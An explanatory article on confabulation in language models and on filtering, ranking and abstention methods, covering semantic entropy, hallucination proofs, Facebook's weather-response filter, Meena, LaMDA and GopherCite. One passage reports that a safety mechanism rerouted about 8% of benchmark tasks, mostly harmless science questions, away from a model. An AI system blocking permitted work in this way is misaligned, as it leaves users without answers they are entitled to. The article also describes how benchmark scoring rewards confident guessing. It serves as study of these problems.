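# Confabulation in language models: filtering and ranking candidate outputs

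## What confabulation is, and how filters and rankers act on it

A language model writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. Its false statements read as fluently as its true ones, and most people call them all hallucinations. Confabulation is a narrower term. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. In the paper's example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C, a mutant protein, and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

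Because confabulated answers are arbitrary, a second attempt may come out differently. A developer can therefore have the model make several attempts, discard the ones that look false, and return the best of the rest. Developers have built systems this way since at least 2019. How well the method works depends on the kind of error the model makes and on how good the checks are.

### What the term leaves out

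Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from errors that a model makes consistently. A model may make consistent errors because it learned a common misconception from its training text, because training rewarded it for a falsehood, or because it reasons badly in a systematic way. These errors also appear as confident false sentences, but the model tends to repeat them when sampled again.

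Some errors are hard to classify as either confabulation or systematic error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, never the correct 1. The answer varies, as a confabulation does, but the cause is probably systematic, because models process text in multi-letter chunks and handle single letters poorly. The same paper has a clearer example of confabulation. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

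Harmful text is a separate problem from confabulation, because it can be entirely true. Instructions for making a poison can be accurate, so a filter against harm has to detect something other than falsehood. Such filters already run in public products. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's safety mechanism rerouted about 8% of the test tasks to a different model. Most of the rerouted tasks were science questions from standard benchmarks, and presumably few were dangerous.

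### Why models confabulate, and how often

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace the problem to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, which fits the model to a very large body of text. The model learns spelling and grammar because they recur throughout that text. But a private person's birthday may appear only in one obituary, and no pattern would reveal it. In a simplified setting with random facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

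Their proof bears directly on filtering, because any language model can also be used to classify statements. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and invalid otherwise. They show that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier misclassifies statements, less some correction terms that are small for facts like birthdays. So the facts on which a model confabulates are ones it also cannot classify. A filter that has learned from the same text will fail on the same facts. Without information from another source, it can only detect that the model is unsure.

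Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual scoring encourages them. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini did better, with 20.6% right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest.

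Sources disagree about whether confabulation can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because an abstention fails to match the truth but is not a false statement.

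Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests factual recall across business, law, health, software and other fields. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% of answers correct and a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 67, which implies that about 12% were wrong. Confabulations make up at most that share, since it includes errors the model would repeat every time. The benchmark cannot show which wrong answers were arbitrary, because the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies only one attempt at each of the 3,000 questions. When *AA-Omniscience* launched in 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, though the question set has changed since.

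### Generating, filtering and ranking

At each step of writing, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In sampling, the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. Near zero, it almost always draws the most likely token, and at higher values it draws unlikely ones more often. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Running the process several times on the same request, with different random seeds, produces several complete outputs, called candidates. The temperature has to be high enough for the candidates to differ, because the later stages can't choose between identical answers.

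A filter then accepts or rejects each candidate, usually by comparing a classifier's score with a threshold. Next, a ranker orders the accepted candidates by some score and returns the top one. Either stage may use a verifier, which is a model, test or program that judges whether a candidate, or a single claim in it, is correct. For example, a test suite can check a piece of code, and a second model can check a date by looking it up.

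The same classifier score could be used to filter candidates or to rank them, so the choice depends on the property being checked. For example, a medical answer must not exceed a drug's maximum dose. If the dose is only one component of an overall score, a ranker can still select an answer with a dangerous dose because it is clearer and more complete than the others. A ranker also always returns one of the candidates it receives, even if they are all false. A filter rejects any candidate that fails the dose check, however good it is otherwise. It may reject all of them, which is the right result when none is acceptable.

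Clarity, by contrast, is a matter of degree, so any threshold is artificial. A cut-off of 0.7 would treat candidates scoring 0.71 and 0.99 as equal and discard one scoring 0.69, which might be the only usable answer. A ranker preserves the order of the candidates, which is the useful information here.

When the filter rejects every candidate, the system abstains by returning no answer or a safe fallback, such as a referral to a doctor. How readily it should abstain depends on how harmful errors are. In Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme, a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error loses *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right; with a penalty of 9, it should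 be more than 90% likely. An invented expansion of an acronym might deserve the low penalty, and a wrong capacity limit for an elevator the high one.

The rule requires a reliable estimate of *p*, and the models' own estimates were poor. With the penalty stated in the prompt, four leading models of early 2026 all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

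They also tried a simple filter. The model answers twice, the same model judges whether the two answers agree, and the system abstains if they do not. With Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, and correct ones fell from 71% to 61%. The filter therefore removed roughly two thirds of the wrong answers and one in seven of the correct ones. A system that abstains less gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%). It was also more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacked the correct one, and its net score stayed level.

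### A worked example

A filter makes a wrong acceptance when it lets through a false or harmful candidate, and a wrong rejection when it removes a sound one. If 300 of a model's 1,000 candidates are false, and the filter rejects 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones, then 30 false and 630 true candidates get through. About 4.5% of the accepted candidates (30 of 660) are therefore false.

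In general, if *f* is the share of false candidates, *a* the rate of wrong acceptance and *r* the rate of wrong rejection, the share is

$$\frac{f a}{f a + (1-f)(1-r)}.$$

The result depends on *f* as well as on the filter, and the same filter does much worse when correct candidates are rare.

The filter rejects 34% of all candidates (0.27 false and 0.07 true). If the system generates five independent candidates per request, the filter rejects all five, and the system has to abstain, on only about 0.5% of requests (0.34⁵). Coverage, the share of requests with at least one correct candidate, is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. No filter or ranker can answer a larger share correctly, because it can only select from the candidates the model generated.

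That calculation depends heavily on the samples being independent. At the opposite extreme, the model is always right on 70% of requests and repeats one wrong answer on the other 30%. Coverage then drops to 70%, and extra samples do not raise it. The effect of the repeated wrong answers depends on whether the filter's mistakes also repeat. If the filter judges each of the five copies afresh, perhaps because their wording differs, it accepts at least one copy of a false answer 41% of the time. If it gives all five the same verdict, the result is the same as generating a single candidate. In the table, the ranker picks among accepted candidates at random because it has no information about truth.

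| Five candidates per request | Coverage | Requests with no answer | False share of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 99.8% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Repeated errors, filter judges each afresh | 70% | 18% | 15% |
| Repeated errors, filter repeats its verdict | 70% | 34% | 4.5% |

In all three rows the filter has the same error rates, and in the long run about 4.5% of the candidates it accepts are false. A developer who measured the filter on single candidates could not tell which row applied.

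Real models fall in between. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample gave the same wrong answer as the model's default response. Across nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. If that pattern holds for newer and larger systems, confabulation will make up a shrinking share of errors, and drawing more samples will help less.

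Self-consistent errors are also harder to catch, so the filter in the example would probably reject fewer than 90% of them. Tan and colleagues scored detectors by how often they rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so chance is 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy, which relies on disagreement between samples, scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A classifier that read the model's internal activations dropped less, from 0.92 to 0.79.

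A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a classifier that read Qwen2.5-14B's activations as it processed the Llama 3.1 8B answers raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87. This is a good reason to choose a verifier from a different model family than the generator.

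### When several candidates survive

Suppose that all of this goes well and three of the five candidates pass. The filter has only established that each one cleared the threshold, so the ranker must choose among them, and its scores also contain error. Say two candidates score 0.84 and 0.82, and the error on each score is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. With no other information, the higher-scoring candidate is truly better only about 61% of the time. The error can also be systematic. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that reward models, which are scorers that learn from human preferences, inherit annotators' preference for confident and fluent answers over hedged ones. When two candidates are otherwise level, that preference can decide which one the user sees. Candidates whose scores differ by less than the scorer's error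 are near-equal, but they may still disagree on something important, such as a date or a dose. Neither the filter nor the ranker, as described so far, gives a sound reason to prefer one of them.

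## Facebook's weather assistant: putting a filter before the ranker

Rankers are older than filters. In the 1990s, researchers were building programs that produced many versions of a sentence and used statistics to pick one. In 2019, a Facebook team working on responses for a weather assistant found that ranking was not enough and added a filter before the ranker.

### Ranking alone

*Two-Level, Many-Paths Generation* (Knight and Hatzivassiloglou, 1995) described a generator that used statistics to fill gaps in its hand-written knowledge of language. Langkilde and Knight (1998), in *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge*, developed the idea into Nitrogen, the last step of a Japanese–English translation system. Japanese often doesn't specify whether a noun is singular or plural, so Nitrogen left such choices open. Its rules produced every version they allowed, usually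 trillions stored in a compact network, and most were awkward or somewhat ungrammatical. A second program then picked the most fluent version, using counts of how often pairs of words occur together in English text. For example, the rules might produce both "photos" and "photoes", and the counts would favor "photos". Langkilde and Knight acknowledged that word pairs could not handle agreement between words far apart in a sentence.

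In *SPoT* (2001), Walker, Rambow and Rogati trained a ranker on human ratings instead. For each turn of a travel-booking dialogue, their program generated up to 20 versions of the system's next response. Two judges rated 1,868 of these from 1 to 5. One direct question about when the caller wanted to fly got a 5, while a version that began "Leaving in September. Leaving on the 1st." got a 2. On turns it had not seen in training, the ranker's choices averaged 4.56, compared with 4.82 for the best available versions and 2.76 for random choices. Ranking worked well here partly because 97% of the turns had at least one version rated 4 or higher.

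Neural networks made candidates easier to produce but less reliable. *Generate, Filter, and Rank* (Challa, Upasani and colleagues, 2019) identifies three problems with relying on ranking alone for such candidates. A ranker based on word statistics gives low scores to rare words, so it can mark down a good forecast because the town has an unusual name. If the ranker doesn't also take the data behind the forecast as input, it can't check whether the sentence is correct, and it may score a common phrase above the right one. Finally, it returns a candidate even when all of them are bad.

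Challa and colleagues argue that these faults all arise because the ranker's score mixes acceptability with naturalness. They regard acceptability (correct grammar and content) as objective and naturalness as subjective. Their solution is to remove unacceptable candidates first, then rank the rest by naturalness.

Grammar is less objective than this suggests. The paper counts "it'll be scattered clouds" as an error, but many people talk that way. In a later Facebook paper, *Building Adaptive Acceptability Classifiers for Neural NLG*, Batra, Jain and colleagues (2021) warn that their own classifiers enforce informal Standard American English and may not suit every use. The case for a separate filter still holds, because it only requires the developer to have some standard that fluency should never override.

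### The experiment

Each scenario was a small record of weather data, such as London, 32 degrees Fahrenheit, heavy blowing snow. Challa and colleagues collected human-written responses to records like this and built four generators from them. Three were LSTMs, a type of neural network common before today's language models. The fourth retrieved a human-written response to a similar record and swapped in the new values. Each generator produced three responses per scenario, for up to twelve candidates in total.

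After the team dropped near-duplicates, about 33,000 responses remained. People had judged whether each one was grammatical and whether it matched the data. About 44% were ungrammatical, and 14% did not match the data. Typical mistakes were "an 61 percent chance", "1 degrees", and "with cloudy skies with snow showers".

The filter was a convolutional neural network, a classifier that here looked for patterns in runs of two to five words. A program first replaced place names, dates and numbers with placeholders, so that an unusual town name could not count against a response. The classifier also received a label identifying the generator that produced the response.

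Challa and colleagues set the filter's threshold for 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the responses it accepted were grammatical. At that setting, it kept 72.8% of the grammatical responses (its recall) and rejected the rest. About 42% of the test responses were ungrammatical, so these figures imply that the filter accepted about 2% of the ungrammatical ones.

The ranker was a simple statistical model of word sequences in human-written forecasts. Adding the filter before it cut the share of top responses that were ungrammatical from 29.4% to 2.4%, and the share that misstated the data from 8.2% to 0.75%.

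In 12% of scenarios, none of the candidates was grammatical. Even a perfect ranker would have failed on these, so they account for about 12 of the 29.4 percentage points, and ranking errors account for the other 17.

Scenarios in which every candidate is bad may also account for much of the error that remained after filtering, because the filter could wrongly accept any of the candidates. If it accepts 2% of ungrammatical candidates and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of twelve in about 22% of these scenarios. That is 2.6% of all scenarios, about the same as the whole remaining error rate. The estimate is rough and probably too high, since dropping duplicates left some scenarios with fewer than twelve candidates.

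The 2.4% figure may be too favorable, because Challa and colleagues ranked the responses for every scenario in their dataset, apparently including responses the classifier was trained on. They also do not say how they counted scenarios in which the filter rejected every response. They measured errors but not naturalness, so the experiment does not show whether the ranker chose well among the candidates that passed the filter.

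### Lost responses and the template fallback

The filter wrongly rejected a much larger share of grammatical responses from two of the four generators. At 98% precision, it kept 96.8% and 95.5% of the grammatical responses from the two better LSTMs, but only 25.2% from the third LSTM and 9.8% from the retrieval system. One reason is that about 69% of the better LSTMs' responses were grammatical, against about 37% for the other two generators, and a filter has to be much stricter to reach 98% precision when fewer of the responses are grammatical. The retrieval system also made different kinds of mistakes, such as spelling errors copied from human writers. Training the classifier only on that system's responses raised the share of grammatical ones it kept, but only to 23.2%. A developer who adds a generator for variety may therefore find that the filter removes most of what it contributes.

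When no candidate passes the filter, Challa and colleagues suggest falling back on a template, a sentence that people have written in advance, sometimes with blanks for the data. Their example is "Here's your weather forecast", which is dull but appears with a card showing the temperature and conditions, so the user still gets the forecast.

This fallback makes such a strict filter reasonable. Discarding more than a quarter of the sound responses does little harm if the replacement is a plain sentence with the same information on a card. It would do much more harm in an assistant that answers medical questions, where the fallback would leave the question unanswered.

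### Human mistakes and machine mistakes

Challa and colleagues had to collect their own training data because the obvious existing source, NUCLE, did not work. NUCLE is a collection of essays by students learning English, with every grammatical error marked and corrected. The team trained the same kind of classifier on the essays, on the weather responses, and on both.

| Training data | Test data | Recall at 98% precision |
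|---|---|---|
| Essays | Essays | 62.4% |
| Essays | Weather responses | Never reached 98% precision |
| Essays and weather responses | Weather responses | 52.5% |
| Weather responses | Weather responses | 71.9% |

On the weather responses, the classifier trained on essays performed worse than no filter. Its highest precision was 56.8%, at 80% recall. Accepting every response would have given 57.8% precision and perfect recall, since 57.8% of the test responses were grammatical. Adding the essays to the weather data lowered recall from 71.9% to 52.5%.

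This is because students and neural networks make different mistakes. The LSTMs often repeated "with" or "and" as they tried to fit all the data into one sentence, or left out a word such as "degrees". Neither kind of error matches any category in the essay collection. A leading grammar-correction system of the time also missed all the typical machine errors that Challa and colleagues list, though it corrected "will includes", a mistake a student might make.

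Human labels on a generator's own output are expensive and go out of date when the generator changes, so Batra and colleagues looked for a way to produce realistic errors automatically. In their most consistent method, they hid words in the generator's training sentences and filled the gaps with a language model trained on the same sentences. Other models then sorted the results into acceptable and unacceptable examples. For comparison, the researchers also trained classifiers on simple artificial edits, such as deleting or repeating a phrase.

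Training on more realistic errors helped the classifiers catch more unacceptable responses, but they still missed a large share. On weather responses, a classifier trained on the simple edits caught 50.6% of the unacceptable ones, and adding the more realistic errors raised this to 59.4%. On alarm responses, the classifier trained on simple edits caught none of the 102 unacceptable ones, while one trained on realistic errors caught 33.9%.

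Current detectors of false statements still have this problem. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested how well several of them mark the unsupported words in a text, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. One detector scored 0.835 on summaries from the dataset it was trained on, but 0.323 and 0.357 on two other sets of summaries. GPT-5-mini, prompted without special training, scored 0.541 on the first set and 0.387 and 0.514 on the others.

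Huang and Lane explain that the trained detector had learned how common errors were in its training data and predicted a similar rate on other datasets. Annotators had marked about 3% of the words in the training data as unsupported, but about 47% in one of the other datasets. Some of the gap may also reflect differences in the annotators' guidelines. Either way, a filter's published accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform on a new generator, so a developer has to measure it again on that generator's output.

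### Grammar and truth

The 2019 filter checked only grammar. Its input did not include the weather record, and placeholders replaced the numbers in each response, so it could not distinguish a response that gave the temperature as 23 degrees from one that correctly gave 32. Yet responses that misstated the data became much rarer. Presumably many of them were also ungrammatical, or came from the weaker generators whose output the filter mostly removed. Challa and colleagues caution that a grammar filter does not solve the correctness problem.

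The overlap between bad grammar and wrong content has probably shrunk since then. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Kasner and Dušek had several small open models write texts from structured data, including weather forecasts. The texts were generally fluent, but 76% to 86% of them contained at least one factual or semantic error. Larger and newer models should make fewer errors, but a grammar filter would catch few of those that remain and would let nearly all confabulations through, because they are fluent.

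Facebook's later production system did check content. *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG* (Arun, Batra and colleagues, 2020) describes a generator that labeled each phrase of its response with the item of data it expressed. A program compared these labels with the ones in the input, and if any were missing or added, the assistant used a template instead. In the team's experience, a response that failed this check was always wrong, but one that passed could still be unacceptable, for example because it used the wrong tense. To keep the assistant fast, the models produced only one candidate per request, so the system did no ranking.

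Arun and colleagues did consider several candidates when they used a larger model to write training examples offline. They searched for one candidate, then five, then ten, and took the first that passed the check. They noticed that lower-ranked candidates that passed were often wrong anyway. One would expect this if correct candidates are rarer further down the list.

Even the content check only compared the response with the weather record, so it would have passed a response that repeated a wrong temperature from the record. The record was still a great advantage because it specified what a correct response should contain. Open conversation usually provides no such record. For that setting, Google's LaMDA combined a safety filter with a quality ranking and a search step.

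## Google's LaMDA: a safety filter, a quality ranking and a search step

Google had no record to check a chatbot's replies against, so it at first chose among them using the probabilities the model assigned. LaMDA, the chat model Google described in January 2022, instead used predictions of how people would rate each reply, and added a search step to check facts. LaMDA is long obsolete, but Google described each stage in enough detail to show what it contributed.

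### Meena: ranking by likelihood

Meena was a chatbot that Google trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. For each turn, it sampled 20 replies and returned the one the model gave the highest probability. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) called this method sample-and-rank in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. In their examples, the score is the logarithm of the reply's probability divided by the reply's length in tokens. Without that division, short replies would have a large advantage, because each added token lowers the reply's probability.

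However, very high probability is a bad sign. When Adiwardana and colleagues searched for the most probable answers to "Why do you like the ocean?", the top results included "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Both were far more probable than any of the sampled replies, which were more varied and mostly better. Sampling 20 candidates instead of one raised Meena's quality score by about 10 percentage points. With 400 candidates, its replies made less sense than with 20, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a highly probable but bad reply.

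The quality score was the average of the percentage of replies that raters found sensible and the percentage they found specific to the conversation. Scoring sensibleness alone would have rewarded evasive replies. Raters found 70% of replies sensible from a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", compared with 62% from the neural chatbot DialoGPT.

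Meena also repeated itself in about a third of its conversations. The team added a rule that discarded any candidate sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn, and the quality score rose from 74% to 79%, compared with 86% for people. Ranking by likelihood had not prevented the repetition, probably because language models tend to give repeated text a high probability. Facebook's system also used a filter to remove a fault that could not be found from the ranker's score.

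### Predicting human ratings

LaMDA's base model used the same method, generating 16 candidate replies and scoring them by likelihood and length. In *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications*, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) then trained the model to predict human ratings and used those predictions to choose among its replies.

The same model generated and rated the replies. Each rating example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality, such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0, in that order. To score a new reply, the program appends the name of the quality and reads the probability the model gives to the desired rating. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply and needs only a few more tokens. The drawback, as the proof by Kalai and colleagues implies, is that a rating stage inside the generator adds information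 about what people thought of its replies, but no new knowledge of the world.

The quality ratings came from 6,400 conversations that crowdworkers held with LaMDA. Five other workers judged each reply, which counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of them said yes. A worker could mark a reply specific only if they found it sensible, and interesting only if they also found it specific.

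The safety ratings came from 8,000 further conversations, some of which were deliberate attempts to provoke bad replies. Three workers checked each reply against a list of rules on harm, bias and misinformation. A reply counted as safe only if, for each rule, at least two workers found no violation. About 13.5% of the 48,348 replies failed. The rules treat medical and financial advice as potential harms, so even an accurate answer about a drug could fail. All the rules feed into one score, so a developer cannot be stricter about one kind of harm than another. Thoppilan and colleagues call this a key limitation.

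When LaMDA answers, it drops every candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold and ranks the rest by

$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

The team gave sensibleness three times the weight of specificity or interestingness because this worked well in practice. The description of this stage doesn't include the threshold or a fallback if every candidate fails.

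### A near-tie

Suppose two replies pass the safety filter. The first has probabilities of 0.95 for sensible, 0.60 for specific and 0.30 for interesting, which gives a score of 3.75 out of 5. The second has 0.90, 0.70 and 0.36, which gives 3.76. LaMDA returns the second, even though it is twice as likely not to make sense (10% against 5%).

An error of 0.004 in one estimate of sensibleness would reverse the order, and the ratings behind these estimates are much less precise than that. When Adiwardana and colleagues had people judge Meena's replies, the raters agreed with each other 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Changing the weight on sensibleness from 3 to 4 would also reverse the order, with the first reply winning by 4.70 to 4.66. The formula doesn't show which of these near-equal candidates people would prefer, though one is the safer choice and the other is livelier.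 Challa and colleagues put a filter before their ranker to prevent this kind of trade. LaMDA filtered for safety before ranking, but left sensibleness in the weighted sum, where a high enough score for interestingness can outweigh it.

The formula also contains no term for truth. Raters were told to mark factually wrong replies as not sensible, but to judge this by common sense, so P(sensible) mainly reflects errors that an ordinary person would notice. The safety filter covers falsehoods only if they could cause harm. A fluent made-up claim about an obscure artist would probably pass both stages, and the other two terms might even raise its ranking, because invented details are specific and often interesting.

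### The search step

Thoppilan and colleagues give an example of such an invention. A user asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft reply praised them and added that she was one of the artists who inspired the painter Joan Miró. But Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

Before the user sees a draft, LaMDA can check it with a search system, a calculator and a translator. The model generates a query from the conversation and the draft, then uses the result to generate either another query or the final reply, with a limit of four queries in this example. Here it searched twice for "Miró and Gascoigne". The second search returned the next result on the list, a passage about how Gascoigne had practiced Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The final reply left out Miró, mentioned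 the flower arranging instead, and linked to the source.

LaMDA learned to do this from crowdworkers, who read its replies, looked up any factual claims with the same tools, and rewrote the replies to fit what they found. The training data contained 40,000 of these turns and another 9,000 in which people labeled the model's own queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect.

Unlike filtering and ranking, rewriting can produce a true reply even if all 16 candidates contain a false claim, which is why later medical systems correct their answers claim by claim. But a rewrite can also introduce a new error. The search for Miró found no support for the claim but did not establish that it was false, and the model changed the subject.

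### What each stage added

Google measured the groundedness and informativeness of LaMDA's replies, which Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) define in a blog post also titled *LaMDA*. Groundedness is the share of replies with claims about the world that authoritative sources can support, out of all replies that contain such claims. Informativeness is the number of these supported replies as a share of all replies, including small talk. The table gives both percentages for the largest model, which has 137 billion parameters.

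| | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| With filter and quality ranking | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| With search as well | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

Unsafe replies fell from 12% to 5.4% with the filter and ranking, in test conversations where people had tried to provoke such replies. The results do not show how much of the drop came from the filter, because the team also retrained the generator on cleaner data at the same stage.

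Groundedness reached 73.2%, but 10 of the 15 points gained came before LaMDA could search. The better data and the raters' instruction about factual errors may both have helped. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made any factual claim, which rose from 71% for the base model to 74% with the filter and ranking and 85% with search. The share of all replies containing an unsupported claim was therefore about 30%, 24% and 23%, respectively. Search did little to reduce replies with unsupported claims, and mostly led LaMDA to state more facts that it could support.

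LaMDA also supplied a link in 65% of the replies that needed one. Crowdworkers with the same search tools were far better than LaMDA at making supported claims, though LaMDA was more informative than crowdworkers without tools. LaMDA could still make blatant errors. In one conversation, it correctly output that there was no evidence Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, but a few turns later it generated the claim that he had brought back rock samples from it.

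### GopherCite: ranking by quoted evidence

LaMDA's ranker scored how a reply would strike a reader, while a separate step handled factual accuracy. Two months later, Google's sister company DeepMind presented a system that used evidence in the ranking itself. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes this system, GopherCite, which is built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

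GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and samples several answers from each of the top results. Each answer consists of a claim and a quotation meant to support it. The program restricts the model's quotations to exact text from the source, so the model cannot invent a quotation, although it can pick one that is irrelevant or misleading.

A reward model then scores each answer, and GopherCite returns the highest-scoring one. The team trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. It also learned to predict whether an answer was both plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince the reader that the whole answer was true). Like the human raters, the reward model is given the quotation but not the rest of the page.

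On short factual questions, people judged the model's first answer both supported and plausible 50% of the time. Choosing the best of 64 answers raised this to 80%. Answers that human annotators had taken from Wikipedia scored 83.5%. On questions that asked for an explanation, the best version of the system reached 67%. The samples were small, with 115 factual questions and 121 explanation questions, so each of these figures could be off by six or seven points.

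### Declining to answer

GopherCite used the same score to decide when to abstain, returning "I don't know" if the best answer scored below a threshold. When the best answer falls below the threshold, every other candidate does too, so a system with a single score can filter and rank in either order with the same result. The order matters in LaMDA because it filters by a safety score and ranks by a separate quality score.

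Menick and colleagues could set the threshold so that GopherCite declined any given share of questions. When it declined about 30%, the share of its answers that were good rose from 80% to 90% on factual questions and from 67% to 80% on explanations. For every 100 questions, the results are roughly as follows.

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, answering all | 80 | 20 | 0 |
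| Factual questions, declining 30% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Explanations, answering all | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Explanations, declining 30% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On factual questions, the threshold removed 13 of the 20 bad answers, but it also removed 17 good ones. Under the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues, this raises the score only if the penalty *L* for an error is above about 1.3. On explanations, it removed 19 bad answers and 11 good ones, which raises the score if *L* is above about 0.6. Abstaining helped more on explanations because more of the answers were bad to begin with.

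The team also tried setting the threshold on the probability the generator assigned to its own answer, which Meena had used for ranking. When both methods declined the same share of questions, the remaining answers were better with the reward model. The reward model had learned from people's judgments of evidence, while the generator's probability reflects only how expected the wording is.

### Supported but false

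In these results, an answer counts as good if its quotation supports it, even if the answer is false. Menick and colleagues measured both support and truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular falsehoods. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59.3% of them supported and plausible. Other raters, who saw the same answers with reference answers instead of quotations, judged only 22.4% truthful. The original Gopher model, without search or quotations, scored 31.0% on truthfulness, partly because it more often gave noncommittal answers.

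When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The quotations are real, and the system would probably give the same answers again, so neither answer is a confabulation.

Raters were told that an answer they knew to be false was not supported, but the training data had contained no slogans or fictional worlds, so the scorer had not learned to give such answers low scores. Menick and colleagues point to a deeper problem with the format. Few people have written that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a true answer has nothing to quote, and any candidate that states the truth will rank below one that repeats the slogan. GopherCite correctly answered a question about the myth that people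 use only 10% of their brains, because an article debunking it exists. A ranker that rewards quotations can therefore correct a falsehood only if someone has published a refutation.

Unreliable pages and selective quotation can also mislead readers. GopherCite treats whatever Google Search returns as reliable, and a quotation from one study looks convincing to a reader who does not know that several others failed to replicate it. Cheng and Thoppilan likewise acknowledge that linking a LaMDA reply to a known source does not guarantee accuracy, though it lets the reader judge the source. GopherCite makes this easier because a reader can check a quoted sentence more quickly than a whole web page.

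### From answering time into training

Sampling 16 or 64 replies to return one takes a lot of computation. Both teams found that they could get part of the benefit by using their scores to train the generator. Thoppilan and colleagues ran LaMDA's classifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its original training data, kept the 800,000 that scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained the model on those, which improved the candidates that reached the filter and ranker.

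Menick and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust the model so that its outputs earned higher scores from the same reward model that ranked the answers. On factual questions, this raised the quality of a single answer from 50% to 61%, about a third of the gain from choosing among 64. Combining reinforcement learning with ranking gave 75% on these questions, compared with 80% for ranking alone. The team suggests that reinforcement learning had made the candidates more alike, leaving less variety to choose from, although the training had also leaned toward explanations. On explanation questions, the combination worked best.

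Bard, Google's first public chatbot of this kind, took the same approach. Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* announced that Bard would use a lightweight version of LaMDA, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* reported that the company had tuned it by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Despite this training and the search results, Bard made a factual mistake in a promotional clip in February 2023, and Google lost $100 billion in market value overnight.

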